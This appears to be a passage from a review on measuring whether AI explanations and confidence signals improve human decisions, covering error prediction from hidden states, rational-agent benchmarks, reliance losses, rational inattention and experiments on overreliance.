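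Two of Kirin's corrections to earlier results apply to any test of this type. In an earlier experiment, 56% of the responses already stated the correct conclusion in the text that the predictor read, so the predictor may have been checking answers instead of forecasting errors. The earlier method also compressed the hidden states and the baseline features together, which left the baseline features with almost no influence on the combined predictor. This made the combined predictor a poor test of what the hidden states added.

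A developer can also sample several responses to the same question and use the share that agree as a score. Once Kirin included this agreement in the baseline, the early hidden states did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold. Agreement among explanations would likewise have to improve on agreement among answers, perhaps by revealing when matching answers are given for incompatible reasons.

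Averaging token probabilities also loses information. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) found that average confidence over a reasoning trace distinguishes right from wrong traces, but that a few very confident tokens can hide many doubtful ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) tracked the model's uncertainty as it wrote and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.801 from the first few hundred tokens. Uncertainty fell more steeply in right traces. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) proposes two patterns of failure. In one, the model settles on a wrong path early, so the beginning of the trace is most informative, and in the other it never settles, so the whole trace is needed.

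*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives its correctness predictor only the sequence of token confidences, without the question, the reasoning or the answer. A fair test of a written rationale should include that sequence in the baseline. Otherwise the rationale may appear to add information about uncertainty that a better summary of the token probabilities would have captured.

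Asking the model to state its confidence after each step is less promising. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined 2,017 traces with verified errors and concluded that stated confidence fails to detect errors as they occur.

### Signals inside the model

Other studies of hidden states report high accuracy but use weaker baselines. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), hidden states from before the model wrote any code predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for the length of the request alone. The study also tried removing the part of each hidden state that length could explain, but length is only one of many signs that a task is hard.

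In a more demanding comparison, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted a model's errors either from its own hidden states or from those of other models reading the same question. The model's own states should predict its errors better if they contain evidence that the other models' states lack. Across three models and five datasets, they mostly did not predict better. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so one model's states could predict another's errors.

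When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but still none on mathematics. This makes sense if the states partly show whether the model recalled a fact, which is hard to work out from the question. The study did not add these states to a confidence score, so it is unclear how much of the advantage a good score would already capture.

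*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) did include confidence in the baseline, but mostly to predict the model's judgement of its own answers. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 factual questions, stated its confidence and later judged whether each answer was correct. Its hidden states just after the answer predicted this judgement with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a baseline of token probabilities, stated confidence and whether the answer was right. But the model judged 68% of its wrong answers to be correct, so predicting its judgement is very different from predicting its errors. Token probabilities predicted actual errors with an AUROC of 0.76, and stated confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.74.

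The hidden states did help predict one outcome that depends on the facts: whether Gemma's new answer would be right when it changed a wrong one. They predicted this with an AUROC of 0.614, while the confidence measures did no better than chance, at 0.475. The effect is small, but a developer could use it to decide when to ask the model to try again.

### New data and human readers

An error predictor, like the confidence score it is meant to improve, can fail on data that differs from its training data. In Ye and Durrett's experiment, the predictor with LIME weights worked when they trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on HotpotQA, or the reverse. When they trained it on SQuAD-Adv, the dataset with the largest gain from explanations, it reached only 72.9 on TriviaQA and 71.4 on HotpotQA, worse than the raw probability on both. What it had learned about misleading sentences in SQuAD-Adv did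 not apply to the other two datasets.

Xiao and colleagues found that a predictor can still rank answers well on a new dataset when its calibration is worse. They trained a predictor on multiple-choice questions and tested it on TriviaQA, where it ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA itself. Its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

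Even if a program could use explanations to predict model errors in every setting, that would not show that people can. Ye and Durrett's program combined 163 features after seeing 500 labelled cases, while a person given the same explanation sees a sentence with some words highlighted. Written reasoning is easier to follow, but people may not check it for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read flawed reasoning, and higher trust and agreement went with less success at finding the errors. The study suggests that their trust mainly reflected whether they agreed with the verdict. They were especially likely to miss steps the model had left out.

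The benefit of explanations also varies between AI predictors. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved predictions of a model's answers by about 5 percentage points for stronger AI predictors and 11 to 12 for weaker ones. A result from one trained program is therefore a poor estimate of what a doctor would gain. If the program can use the explanation to predict errors better than she can, the developer can show her its output as a new score.

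The test can also miss value that depends on private information, such as which lung a patient once had surgery on, unless researchers give that information to every predictor they compare.

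## Separating the information in an explanation from how people use it

An explanation that helps a program predict errors may still not improve doctors' decisions. The doctors may misread it, or their decisions may already reflect everything in it. Training might help in the first case, but only a different explanation would help in the second. If an experiment reports only average accuracy with and without the explanation, researchers can't tell which case applies. They try to separate the two by comparing people's actual payoff with the rational benchmark for the same signals.

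### The gap below the benchmark

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, developed this comparison for experiments on charts. They analyse each experiment twice, once with its real participants and once with an ideal decision maker who faces the same cases, payoffs and signals. In the 100-patient example, the ideal decision maker has a total payoff of 50 without a signal and 58 with the score. Wu and colleagues call the payoff without a signal the *rational baseline*. If real doctors with the score reach 53, they gain 3 of the 8 points that the score could add.

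The remaining gap can have two sources. Suppose two doctors see the score and both treat nobody, for a total of 50. When asked for probabilities, one gives 0.3 for every patient, so she has not taken in the differences between them. The other distrusts the system and gives 0.4 for the 20 high-scoring patients and 0.1 for the rest. Someone who saw only her answers and knew how often each was right would treat those 20 patients and reach 58. She took in the information but did not draw the right conclusion from it. With B for the actual payoff and R(reports) for the payoff of an ideal reader who sees only the doctor's stated probabilities, the two losses are

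belief loss = R(score) − R(reports)

optimisation loss = R(reports) − B

Wu and colleagues divide both losses by the value of the signal so that results from different experiments are comparable. Belief loss accounts for the whole gap for the doctor who always answers 0.3, and optimisation loss does for the doctor who distrusts the system. Researchers who recorded only whether the doctors treated each patient could not have distinguished the two cases. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend asking participants for their beliefs, or at least offering them more than two actions.

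Researchers can use the same calculation to spot a badly designed experiment before anyone takes part. In an example by Wu and colleagues, participants decide whether to salt a car park after seeing a temperature forecast. They lose 10 points for salting needlessly and 100 for leaving an icy car park unsalted. The expected temperature is always 5°C, but some forecasts are more uncertain than others. Someone who never salts, which is the best fixed choice, loses 7.96 points on average, while an ideal reader of the full forecast loses 5.69. If participants receive a dollar per decision, minus a cent for each point lost, even ideal use of the forecast raises their expected pay only from 92.0 to 94.3 cents. With so little to gain from studying the forecast, participants may do badly with every version of the display, however clear.

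### Trusting too much and trusting in the wrong cases

Research on AI advice often asks whether people rely on it appropriately, which usually means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition confuses bad decisions with bad luck, because nobody knows in advance which advice is right. They compare payoffs instead.

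Suppose a doctor judges whether each patient is ill before seeing an AI system's judgement. They disagree in 100 cases, so in each case exactly one of them is right. The system is right in 40 of the 50 cases with a sharp scan and 20 of the 50 with a blurred one. The doctor follows the system in 70 of the 100 cases, which she chooses without considering the quality of the scan.

| Who decides | Cases in which they follow the AI | Correct decisions |
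|---|---|---|
| Someone who always follows the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal reader | 50 | 70 |
| Ideal reader who has to follow the AI in 70 cases | 70 | 66 |
| The doctor | 70 | 54 |

The rational baseline is now 60, the higher of the scores from always following the AI and never following it. The benchmark is 70, which the ideal reader reaches by following the AI only on sharp scans. Even she accepts 10 wrong recommendations and rejects 20 right ones, and all 30 would count as inappropriate reliance under the usual definition.

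Guo and colleagues use the third row of the table to split the doctor's loss into two parts. *Reliance loss* is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, here 70 − 66 = 4. *Discrimination loss* is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, here 66 − 54 = 12. (They also divide each by the difference between benchmark and baseline.) Telling the doctor to trust the AI less would not help, even though she follows it more often than the ideal reader does. If she followed it in 50 cases, still without regard to the scans, she would be right only 50 times. She would do better to follow it every time, and better still to learn that its advice is unreliable on blurred scans.

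Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admissions test for American law schools, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. With or without explanations, they did better than either people or the system alone, but achieved only a small part of the further gain possible. Explanations raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, without a significant overall effect. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the system more often than the ideal reader would, but this accounted for very little of their loss, most of which came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

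The two losses can also move in opposite directions. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, some participants made their own prediction before they saw the system's. They had a lower reliance loss than participants who saw the system's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people's overall reliance on the advice closer to the right level without helping them recognise when the advice was good.

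### When a loss is a mistake

The ideal reader knows how often the AI system is right on blurred scans. If nobody has told the doctor this, and she has had no chance to find out, she still has a discrimination loss, but it isn't evidence of poor reasoning.

Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline checked how often experiments meet this standard. They sampled 46 papers from a survey of research on AI-assisted decisions, all described as evaluating people's decisions. They set aside 11 that were purely descriptive or had no correct answer to compare with. The other 35 all claimed to have identified biased behaviour, but only 6 had given participants enough information for an ideal decision maker to work out the best choice. Common problems included scoring the results by a different rule from the one participants had been told, and giving some groups more information or feedback than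 others.

When participants do have enough information, Hullman and her co-authors distinguish four sources of loss. People may start with the wrong probabilities, fail to extract the information from the display, combine it badly with what they already believed, or choose the wrong action given their beliefs. Making an explanation easier to read addresses only the failure to extract information.

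Some researchers argue that leaving out such details is more realistic, because doctors and judges also work without them. Hullman replies that people have different goals and beliefs in an experiment than at work, so they may not guess the missing details as real decision makers would. Each participant may then be solving a slightly different problem. Researchers in the other 29 studies can still learn whether an explanation changed accuracy in their experiment if they assigned people to groups at random, but they cannot conclude from a shortfall in performance that people were irrational.

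### Three values of an explanation

In their paper on evaluating explanations, Guo and colleagues use these benchmarks to define three quantities. X is the input, Z is the explanation, and A is the decision people make without the explanation.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(A) |
| Behavioural value | B with the explanation − B without it |

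The theoretic value is how much the input could improve on the best fixed action. The human-complementary value instead uses people's existing decisions as the baseline. This baseline, R(A), is the payoff an ideal reader could achieve by seeing only those decisions, rather than the payoff people actually get. It therefore includes the value of information that people's decisions reflect, even if they use it badly. The behavioural value is the measured effect on real people, ideally from an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the explanation.

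Guo and colleagues split the theoretic value into a part that the explanation provides by itself and a part that remains in the input:

R(X) − R(∅) = [R(Z) − R(∅)] + [R(X) − R(Z)]

They call these parts *independent* and *contextual*. In the 100-patient example, the theoretic value is 15 if the scans reveal exactly who is ill. The explanation that marks ten patients who are certainly ill has an independent value of 5, so its contextual value is the remaining 10. The human-complementary value splits in the same way, with people's decisions added to the signals on both sides of the comparison.

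Guo and colleagues describe the contextual part as information in the input that the explanation could help people "unlock". But the formula only subtracts what the explanation provides directly, so it doesn't measure whether the explanation helps anyone read the scan. A blank heatmap, for example, has an independent value of 0 and therefore the highest possible contextual value, 15. Only an experiment can show whether an explanation helps people use the information in the input.

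In Guo and colleagues' Definition 6, the formula for human-complementary value also doesn't match the verbal definition. The verbal definition compares an ideal reader who has both the input and people's decisions with one who has only the decisions, which would be R(X, A) − R(A). The formula is R(X) − R(A). The two agree if X contains everything people used to decide, as the paper's notation assumes, but a data set rarely does. In the earlier example with two coins, the state is whether the coins differ, the system's input is the first coin, and the person sees only the second. Suppose she guesses that they differ whenever hers lands heads. Neither her guesses nor the input helps predict the state on its own, so the formula gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The verbal definition gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is what she could gain by learning about the first coin.

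Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues recommend checking whether people's decisions add information beyond the recorded features and, if they do, using the two together to set the upper limit. The verbal definition fits this advice and is better when people may have private information.

### Estimating the benchmark from data

To compute the benchmark, researchers have to estimate the probability of each state given each signal from a limited number of cases. If every patient's scan is different, each scan appears in the data with only one outcome. Researchers who calculated naively from these data would conclude that the ideal reader knows from the scan exactly who is ill. They would assign the full value of perfect information to any set of 100 distinct images, even images unrelated to the illness.

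To avoid this *overfitting*, Guo and colleagues sort similar cases into groups and treat each group as a single signal. They use half of the data to estimate the share of ill patients in each group and choose the best action for it, then measure the payoff of those actions in the other half. With cloud photographs, the groups would have no reliable differences in illness, so any apparent gain in the first half would mostly vanish in the second. They try different numbers of groups and, among the groupings whose payoffs in the two halves differ by less than 0.01, keep the one with the highest payoff. They also require the groups to preserve the known order of the signals, so that an explanation computed from the scan can't appear more informative than the scan.

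Grouping usually makes the benchmark too low, because an ideal reader could also use differences within groups. In the paper on reliance, Guo and colleagues treat the ungrouped estimate as an upper limit and the grouped one as a lower limit. Their main results, including those for the LSAT, use the upper limit, which exaggerates how much participants could have gained. They report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

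The chest X-ray analysis also shows that the human-complementary value depends heavily on how human decisions are recorded. Guo and colleagues put this value at about 0.12 per case, the same as the theoretic value. R(A) must therefore be close to R(∅), which means the doctors' decisions were worth almost nothing by themselves. But the data did not contain decisions about the biopsy in the example. A program inferred the decisions from radiologists' written reports, while the state came from blood tests for heart problems. The human-complementary value may be high because the inferred decisions were a poor record of what the radiologists knew.

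In the paper on information complementarities, Guo and colleagues used the findings in the reports directly and set a payoff that rewarded accurate probabilities instead of a yes-or-no choice. Each of the five AI models compared earlier added at least 20% of the total available value to the reports. The reports also added some value to each model, so here the radiologists evidently knew something that the models' predictions did not reflect.

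### What random heatmaps reveal

A 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan is one of the clearest cases of explanations improving decisions. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some received no help, some saw only an explanation, and others saw the AI system's prediction, either alone or with an aid such as a heatmap of the words that mattered most to the system, similar reviews, a statement of the system's accuracy, or a heatmap of random words.

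Guo and colleagues estimate that the real heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10 compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13). The similar reviews raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11), and the random heatmap by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). Most of the gain from the real heatmap may therefore not have depended on which words it highlighted. The remaining 0.03 could come from its content, but it could also be chance, since the intervals for the two heatmaps overlap.

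The most likely reason is that the AI system was much better at the task than the participants. Guo and colleagues found that participants in every group would have been more accurate on average if they had always followed it, and that even an ideal reader could hardly do better than that. Anything that makes people follow such a system more often will make them more accurate. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 disagreements with a participant. If a display persuades her to follow it in 10 more randomly chosen disagreements, she gains about 8 correct answers and loses about 2. Lai and Tan found that participants accepted the prediction more often when it came with a random heatmap than when it was shown alone, and more often still when it came with a real one.

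Random highlights might also have made people read the reviews more closely. Testing the highlights on a task where the system is no better than the participants would help separate this effect from persuasion, because persuasion would then bring no gain. If the system were right in only half of the disagreements, the same 10 changes would gain 5 correct answers and lose 5.

Bansal and colleagues tested real explanations, though not random highlights, in an experiment where the system had no such advantage. Besides answering the LSAT questions, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Some saw highlighted words supporting the system's top answer, some saw words for both answers, and some saw one or the other depending on the case. Others saw explanations written by experts. Guo and colleagues estimated the effects on accuracy to be between 0.00 and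 0.01 for books and between −0.02 and 0.00 for beers. The only interval entirely below zero, −0.03 to −0.01, was for beer reviews with words for both answers.

The comparison groups also differed. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants without explanations saw the system's confidence, but in the part of Lai and Tan's study used here, they saw only its prediction. An explanation could therefore duplicate the confidence score in the first study but not in the second.

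Guo and colleagues give another reason for the contrast. In the hotel task, people's decisions without explanations contained only about a fifth of the theoretic value. The real heatmaps and similar reviews could each have supplied 26–39% of the missing value on their own. In the sentiment tasks, most explanations could have supplied almost none of the missing value. They conclude that researchers could have predicted the disappointing sentiment result by first testing a small group without explanations.

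Such a pilot would take few resources and could save researchers from testing explanations with nothing to add. But this measure does not reliably predict people's gains. The random heatmap highlighted words that contain little evidence about deception, yet it had about two thirds of the real heatmap's effect. An experiment on explanations should include a group that sees random explanations, and use an AI system that people can't match simply by copying it. Otherwise researchers may attribute a gain to the explanation's content when it comes from persuasion.

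### Finding information that people leave unused

If people already use some of the information in a case, a good explanation should concentrate on the rest. In the paper on information complementarities, Guo and colleagues measure what a signal V would add to a person's decisions D:

complementary information value = R(D, V) − R(D)

Guo and colleagues applied this measure to an experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were *deepfakes* (fabricated or altered with AI). Participants stated a probability for each video, then saw the AI system's probability and could revise their own. Guo and colleagues defined the total attainable value as what an ideal reader would gain from all of these judgements and seven hand-labelled features, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI system's predictions alone provided about 65% of this value, people's first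 judgements about 15% and their revised judgements about 30%.

Participants would have raised their share to 65% by copying the system, yet their revised judgements contained less than half of the information on the screen. General overconfidence cannot explain this, because the ideal reader corrects for it. However, the analysis pools thousands of people who may have revised their judgements in different ways. If one person's 70% means something different from another's, a reader who knew each person's habits could recover some of the lost information.

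In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier version of the analysis, Guo, Wu and colleagues examined which features people had failed to use. Of the seven features, a flickering face would have added the most to people's first judgements and the least to the AI system's predictions, so the system was already using it and people mostly were not. Seeing the system's predictions reduced this unused value only slightly. An explanation that pointed out the flicker might therefore help, but one that pointed out a feature people already use would not, even if that feature affected the system's predictions just as much.

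### Highlighting what people miss

Guo and colleagues turned this idea into an explanation called *ILIV-SHAP* (ILIV stands for instance-level information value). Ordinary SHAP divides the system's prediction among the features, while ILIV-SHAP divides the amount by which the prediction could improve people's decisions. It requires a record of earlier decisions that people made on the same task without help.

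For example, suppose people guess that a certain kind of house sells for $150,000. Without the last of its features, the system would predict $150,000 too. With that feature it predicts $120,000, and houses with this prediction do sell for about $120,000. A prediction of $150,000 would add nothing to people's guesses, while the full prediction reduces their squared error by 30,000², or 9 × 10⁸. The calculation credits this gain to the last feature. Like SHAP, the method repeats the calculation for every order in which the features could enter and takes the average:

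weight of feature i = average over orders of [gain with i and the features before it − gain with only the features before it]

The gain is the improvement over what an ideal reader could do with people's guesses alone. A feature that strongly affects the prediction therefore gets little weight if people's guesses already take it into account.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 421 people in a preregistered experiment on house prices in Ames, Iowa. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised the estimates with an AI system's help. The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered scales, so that participants could see the values but not interpret them. One AI system used all six features and the other used only the four familiar ones. The researchers added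 noise to the first system's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The first system could add more to people's estimates, with a complementary value of 4.61 percentage points of error, compared with 2.00 for the second.

Participants saw the prediction alone, the prediction with SHAP weights, or the weights with highlights on features whose ILIV-SHAP value was worth at least 25 cents of the participant's bonus. The table shows by how many percentage points their average error fell from the first round to the second.

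| AI system | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four familiar features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the first system, SHAP weights alone made almost no difference, but highlights improved the result by about one point. Guo and colleagues had predicted this benefit, and it was statistically significant, but it comes from only the 218 people who used that system. Among the 203 who used the other system, those with highlights improved least. Averaged over both systems, the three kinds of display are almost equal, at 6.0 to 6.2 points. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. Their widths match a calculation that treats every estimate as independent, but each person made 12 estimates with AI help.

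The second row is consistent with the theory behind the highlights, which is that they should help most when the system has information that people lack. But the theory doesn't explain why the highlights appeared to do harm. Perhaps participants gave extra weight to familiar features that they had already used in their first guesses. Whatever the reason, a developer would need to measure the complementary value before deciding to use highlights.

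The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that people make better decisions with a system that has more complementary information. Without an explanation, people improved slightly more with the system that had less of it, and the overall difference between the systems was not significant. Both improvements were also larger than the complementary values of 4.61 and 2.00. Those values measure how much each system adds for an ideal reader of people's guesses, who has already corrected any general tendency to guess too high or too low. Much of the participants' improvement may have come from this kind of correction, which requires no new information about each house.

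The result that an explanation computed from the input adds nothing for an ideal reader also applies to ILIV-SHAP. Once the researchers have collected the earlier guesses and prices, the highlights are a fixed function of the house's features, provided that the house's own sale price is not used to calculate them. An ideal reader would already know what Feature Y means for the price, but the highlights give real participants a summary of what the researchers learned from other people's mistakes, which participants could not have worked out from the screen. A language model can help people in the same way when it supplies a fact from its training data.

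A simpler remedy would use the same data needed for the highlights. From past guesses, predictions and sale prices, a developer can calculate the best estimate given a person's first guess and the system's prediction, and show her that number. The complementary information value measures how much an ideal reader of her guesses would gain from this combination, but the experiment did not compare the combined estimate with the highlights. The combined estimate can use her knowledge only if her first guess reflects it, as with calibrating a score to a doctor's own confidence. Guo and colleagues deliberately built the information gap into their experiment, and leave the case where people have private information to future work.

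## Explanations and the cost of attention

In the deepfake experiment, participants' revised judgements contained less than half of the information on their screens. Absorbing information takes time and effort, so people may have good reason to ignore some of it. An explanation that contains nothing new could still help if it makes the same facts easier to absorb.

### Paying for information

Economists study this choice under the name *rational inattention*, which comes from work by Christopher Sims in 2003. A person decides how closely to look and pays for what she learns. In the most common version, the cost is proportional to the mutual information between the state and the signal she takes in. If V is that signal and κ is the cost of one bit, she chooses V to maximise

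R(V) − κ × I(S; V)

A doctor with a scan can choose any garbling of it, from a glance to a full reading. An explanation computed from the scan adds no information to it. If κ is zero, she reads everything and gains nothing from the explanation, but if κ is above zero, the explanation may lower it.

Suppose 100 patients have a calibrated score of 0.5, and a full reading of a scan would show for certain whether the patient is ill. The payoffs are the usual ones, with 0.5 for not treating. One bit settles a fifty-fifty question, so at κ = 0.25 a full reading of all 100 scans would raise the total payoff from 50 to 75 and cost 25. The doctor does better with a partial reading. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the best choice probabilities for problems of this kind in 2015. When both actions are equally likely overall, as here, their formula gives

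chance of treating an ill patient = 2^(1/κ) / (2^(1/κ) + 2^(0.5/κ))

At κ = 0.25, this chance is 16/20, or 0.8, and she also makes the right choice for 80% of healthy patients. If a heatmap outlines the shadow that matters and halves κ, the chance rises to 256/272, or 0.94. The table shows totals for these patients and for another 100 with a score of 0.9.

| Score | Cost per bit | Payoff from treatment decisions | Cost of attention | Net payoff |
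|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 65.0 | 7.0 | 58.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 (heatmap) | 72.1 | 8.5 | 63.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 90.0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 (heatmap) | 92.1 | 1.8 | 90.2 |

At a score of 0.5, the heatmap raises the net payoff by 5.6, although an ideal reader whose attention took no effort would gain nothing from it. The doctor also puts more total effort into attention, because she takes in more than twice as many bits at half the effort per bit.

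Without the heatmap, she does not look at the scans when the score is 0.9, because with these payoffs and κ = 0.25, looking is worthwhile only for scores between 0.2 and 0.8. She treats all 100 patients, 10 of whom are healthy. She is doing as well as she can given the effort that looking takes, though an observer might say she relies on the system too much. The heatmap widens the range to between 0.06 and 0.94, so she now takes a quick look and avoids treating about 4 of the 10 healthy patients.

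AI advice can also give her more work. If 10 of 100 patients were ill and she had no scores, she would look at no scans. If a system then gave 16 of the patients a score of 0.5, she would start looking at those 16 patients' scans.

Nobody can observe κ directly, so a researcher could explain almost any single level of performance by picking a suitable value. The theory is easier to test when an experiment changes the cost of attention or the payoffs. For example, doubling every payoff should have the same effect on the doctor's choices as halving κ.

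### When an explanation replaces the scan

An explanation that takes little attention to read can also lead the doctor to stop looking at the scan. Suppose she must read a scan in full or not at all, and the attention needed to read one reduces her payoff by 0.2. For the 100 patients with a score of 0.5, reading every scan gives a payoff of 75, or 55 after subtracting 20 for attention. That is more than the 50 she gets without reading any.

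The system then adds a one-line summary of each scan. Reading a summary reduces the payoff by 0.02. The summaries are right for 70% of ill patients and 70% of healthy ones, so they flag 50 patients, 35 of whom are ill. If she treats those 50 without looking at their scans, the payoff is 60, or 58 after subtracting the effort of reading the summaries. Each patient's probability of illness is now 0.7 or 0.3, and reading the scan as well would add only 0.15 per patient to the payoff. That is less than the effort of reading it would subtract, so she stops reading scans.

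The doctor's net payoff has risen by 3 because she saves effort, but the payoff from her treatment decisions has fallen from 75 to 60, and her patients bear that loss. A hospital that tracked only patients' outcomes would find the summary harmful, even though the doctor understands exactly how reliable it is.

If the summary flagged 50 patients at random and the doctor still believed it was right 70% of the time, she would treat 25 ill patients and 25 healthy ones. Her payoff would be 50, the same as if she treated nobody. If she knew the summary was worthless, she would ignore it and go on reading scans. An additional source can lower her net payoff only if she misjudges it or cannot skip it, for the same reason that free information cannot harm an ideal reader.

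### A blurred input and a noisy choice

Guo and colleagues do not quantify the effort that attention takes for their misinformed and misoptimizing readers. The misinformed reader takes in only a garbled version of the input. An explanation helps her if learning how the explanation relates to the state takes less effort than learning how the input does. They argue that people who offer feature weights as an aid implicitly assume that learning from the weights takes less effort.

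The doctor who is right about 80% of patients could be a rationally inattentive reader, who chooses to look more closely when the stakes rise. A misinformed reader's imprecision stays the same whatever the stakes.

A simulation by Guo and colleagues illustrates how redundant information can help such a reader. A language model played the auditor in their toxic-comment audit. The three most important internal features already held nearly all the available information, but the simulated auditor's accuracy rose by 0.02 with three features and by 0.04 with five. The auditor had not extracted everything from the first three, and the other two seem to have made up for some of that. A human auditor would also have to spend time reading the extra features.

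The misoptimizing reader knows the right probabilities but picks actions at random using the softmax formula, so better actions are more likely but not certain. In one version, she learns from an explanation how likely the prediction is to be right. She then weights the prediction by that probability and her own choice by the remainder.

Suppose that her own choices and the system's predictions are each right 70% of the time. An explanation shows that half of the predictions are right 90% of the time and the other half only 50%. If the weights are her chances of following each source, her accuracy rises from 70% to 74%. The explanation would help her more if she always followed the prediction in the first half and her own choice in the second, which would raise her accuracy to 80%, assuming that she is equally accurate in both halves.

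Matějka and McKay's formula has the same form as softmax, so choices that look like random errors can come from a reader who has decided not to look closely. Asking readers for probabilities separates random error from this inattention, just as it separates belief loss from optimisation loss.

### Mazes that are hard to solve

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), reports the most direct test of the effort of checking, in five experiments with 731 participants in total. In their simpler model, a person chooses whether to solve the task, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. They define *overreliance* as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept.

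Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved in pilot studies. The explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

A check that always led to the right exit would raise a participant's accuracy from 0.8 to 1, so checking is worth at most a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. A sensible participant checks only if that gain outweighs the effort. An easy maze takes so little effort that she can solve the whole thing with or without highlights. The explanation should change what she does only when solving the maze is too much effort but tracing the highlighted path is not, as may happen in a hard maze.

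The first experiment had 340 participants and mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. Highlights made no clear difference to overreliance in the easy or medium mazes, but they reduced it in the hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, they also raised accuracy in the hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction in overreliance in the medium mazes too, so the results only partly support the theory. Perhaps the medium mazes were still easy enough for most people to solve.

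Two further experiments varied the explanation. Some participants got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to match to the maze step by step. Others got highlights that stopped at the wall or changed colour after it, which made the mistake more obvious. The easier the explanation was to use, the more it reduced overreliance. In the fourth experiment, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose, which counts against the assumption that a reader's blur is fixed. In the fifth, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

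These results may explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues point to studies in which people answered questions about a text. Reading the explanation took about as much effort as answering the question, so it saved them no effort.

However, the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. A proposed route is much easier to check than to find, and a route through a wall proves that the suggested exit is not supported by a legal path. A heatmap on a chest scan provides no such proof. Guo and colleagues make a related objection to the claim that an explanation must let people verify the answer. They argue that verifiability makes an explanation useful only insofar as it directly reveals the state, which the highlighted path in a maze nearly does.

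### Confidence without accuracy

A rationally inattentive reader becomes more confident only when she has learned something. In the example with a score of 0.5, the heatmap raises her average confidence in her choice from 0.8 to 0.94, and her accuracy rises by the same amount. If an explanation raises people's confidence but leaves their accuracy unchanged, they are treating it as better evidence than it is.

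*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found this pattern in 27 people who solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then either a heatmap or a written rationale.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

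Participants became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence (p = 0.010) without improving accuracy. For each additional point of initial confidence, the odds that a participant would adopt a conflicting answer from the AI were 42% lower. This result fits the theory better, because people who are fairly sure of an answer have less to gain from reconsidering it.

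A second experiment tested 100 people on the same kind of puzzle. Their accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding a rationale, a heatmap or the probability of each option made no significant difference compared with showing the answer alone.

A third experiment, on logic questions from the LSAT, had a very different result. Its 80 participants saw answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 48.5% with the answer alone, 47.0% with probabilities, 55.5% with explanations by human experts and 72.5% with explanations by a language model. The language model's explanations also helped people recover from the AI's mistakes. They corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. (The paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and recovery, so one of them is probably a mistake, but the percentages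 are consistent with each other.)

The effort of checking may explain part of the contrast. To check a written rationale for a visual puzzle, a person has to match words to shapes, much like following written directions through a maze. A rationale for a logic question uses the same words as the question. But that effort does not explain why experts' explanations helped so much less. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

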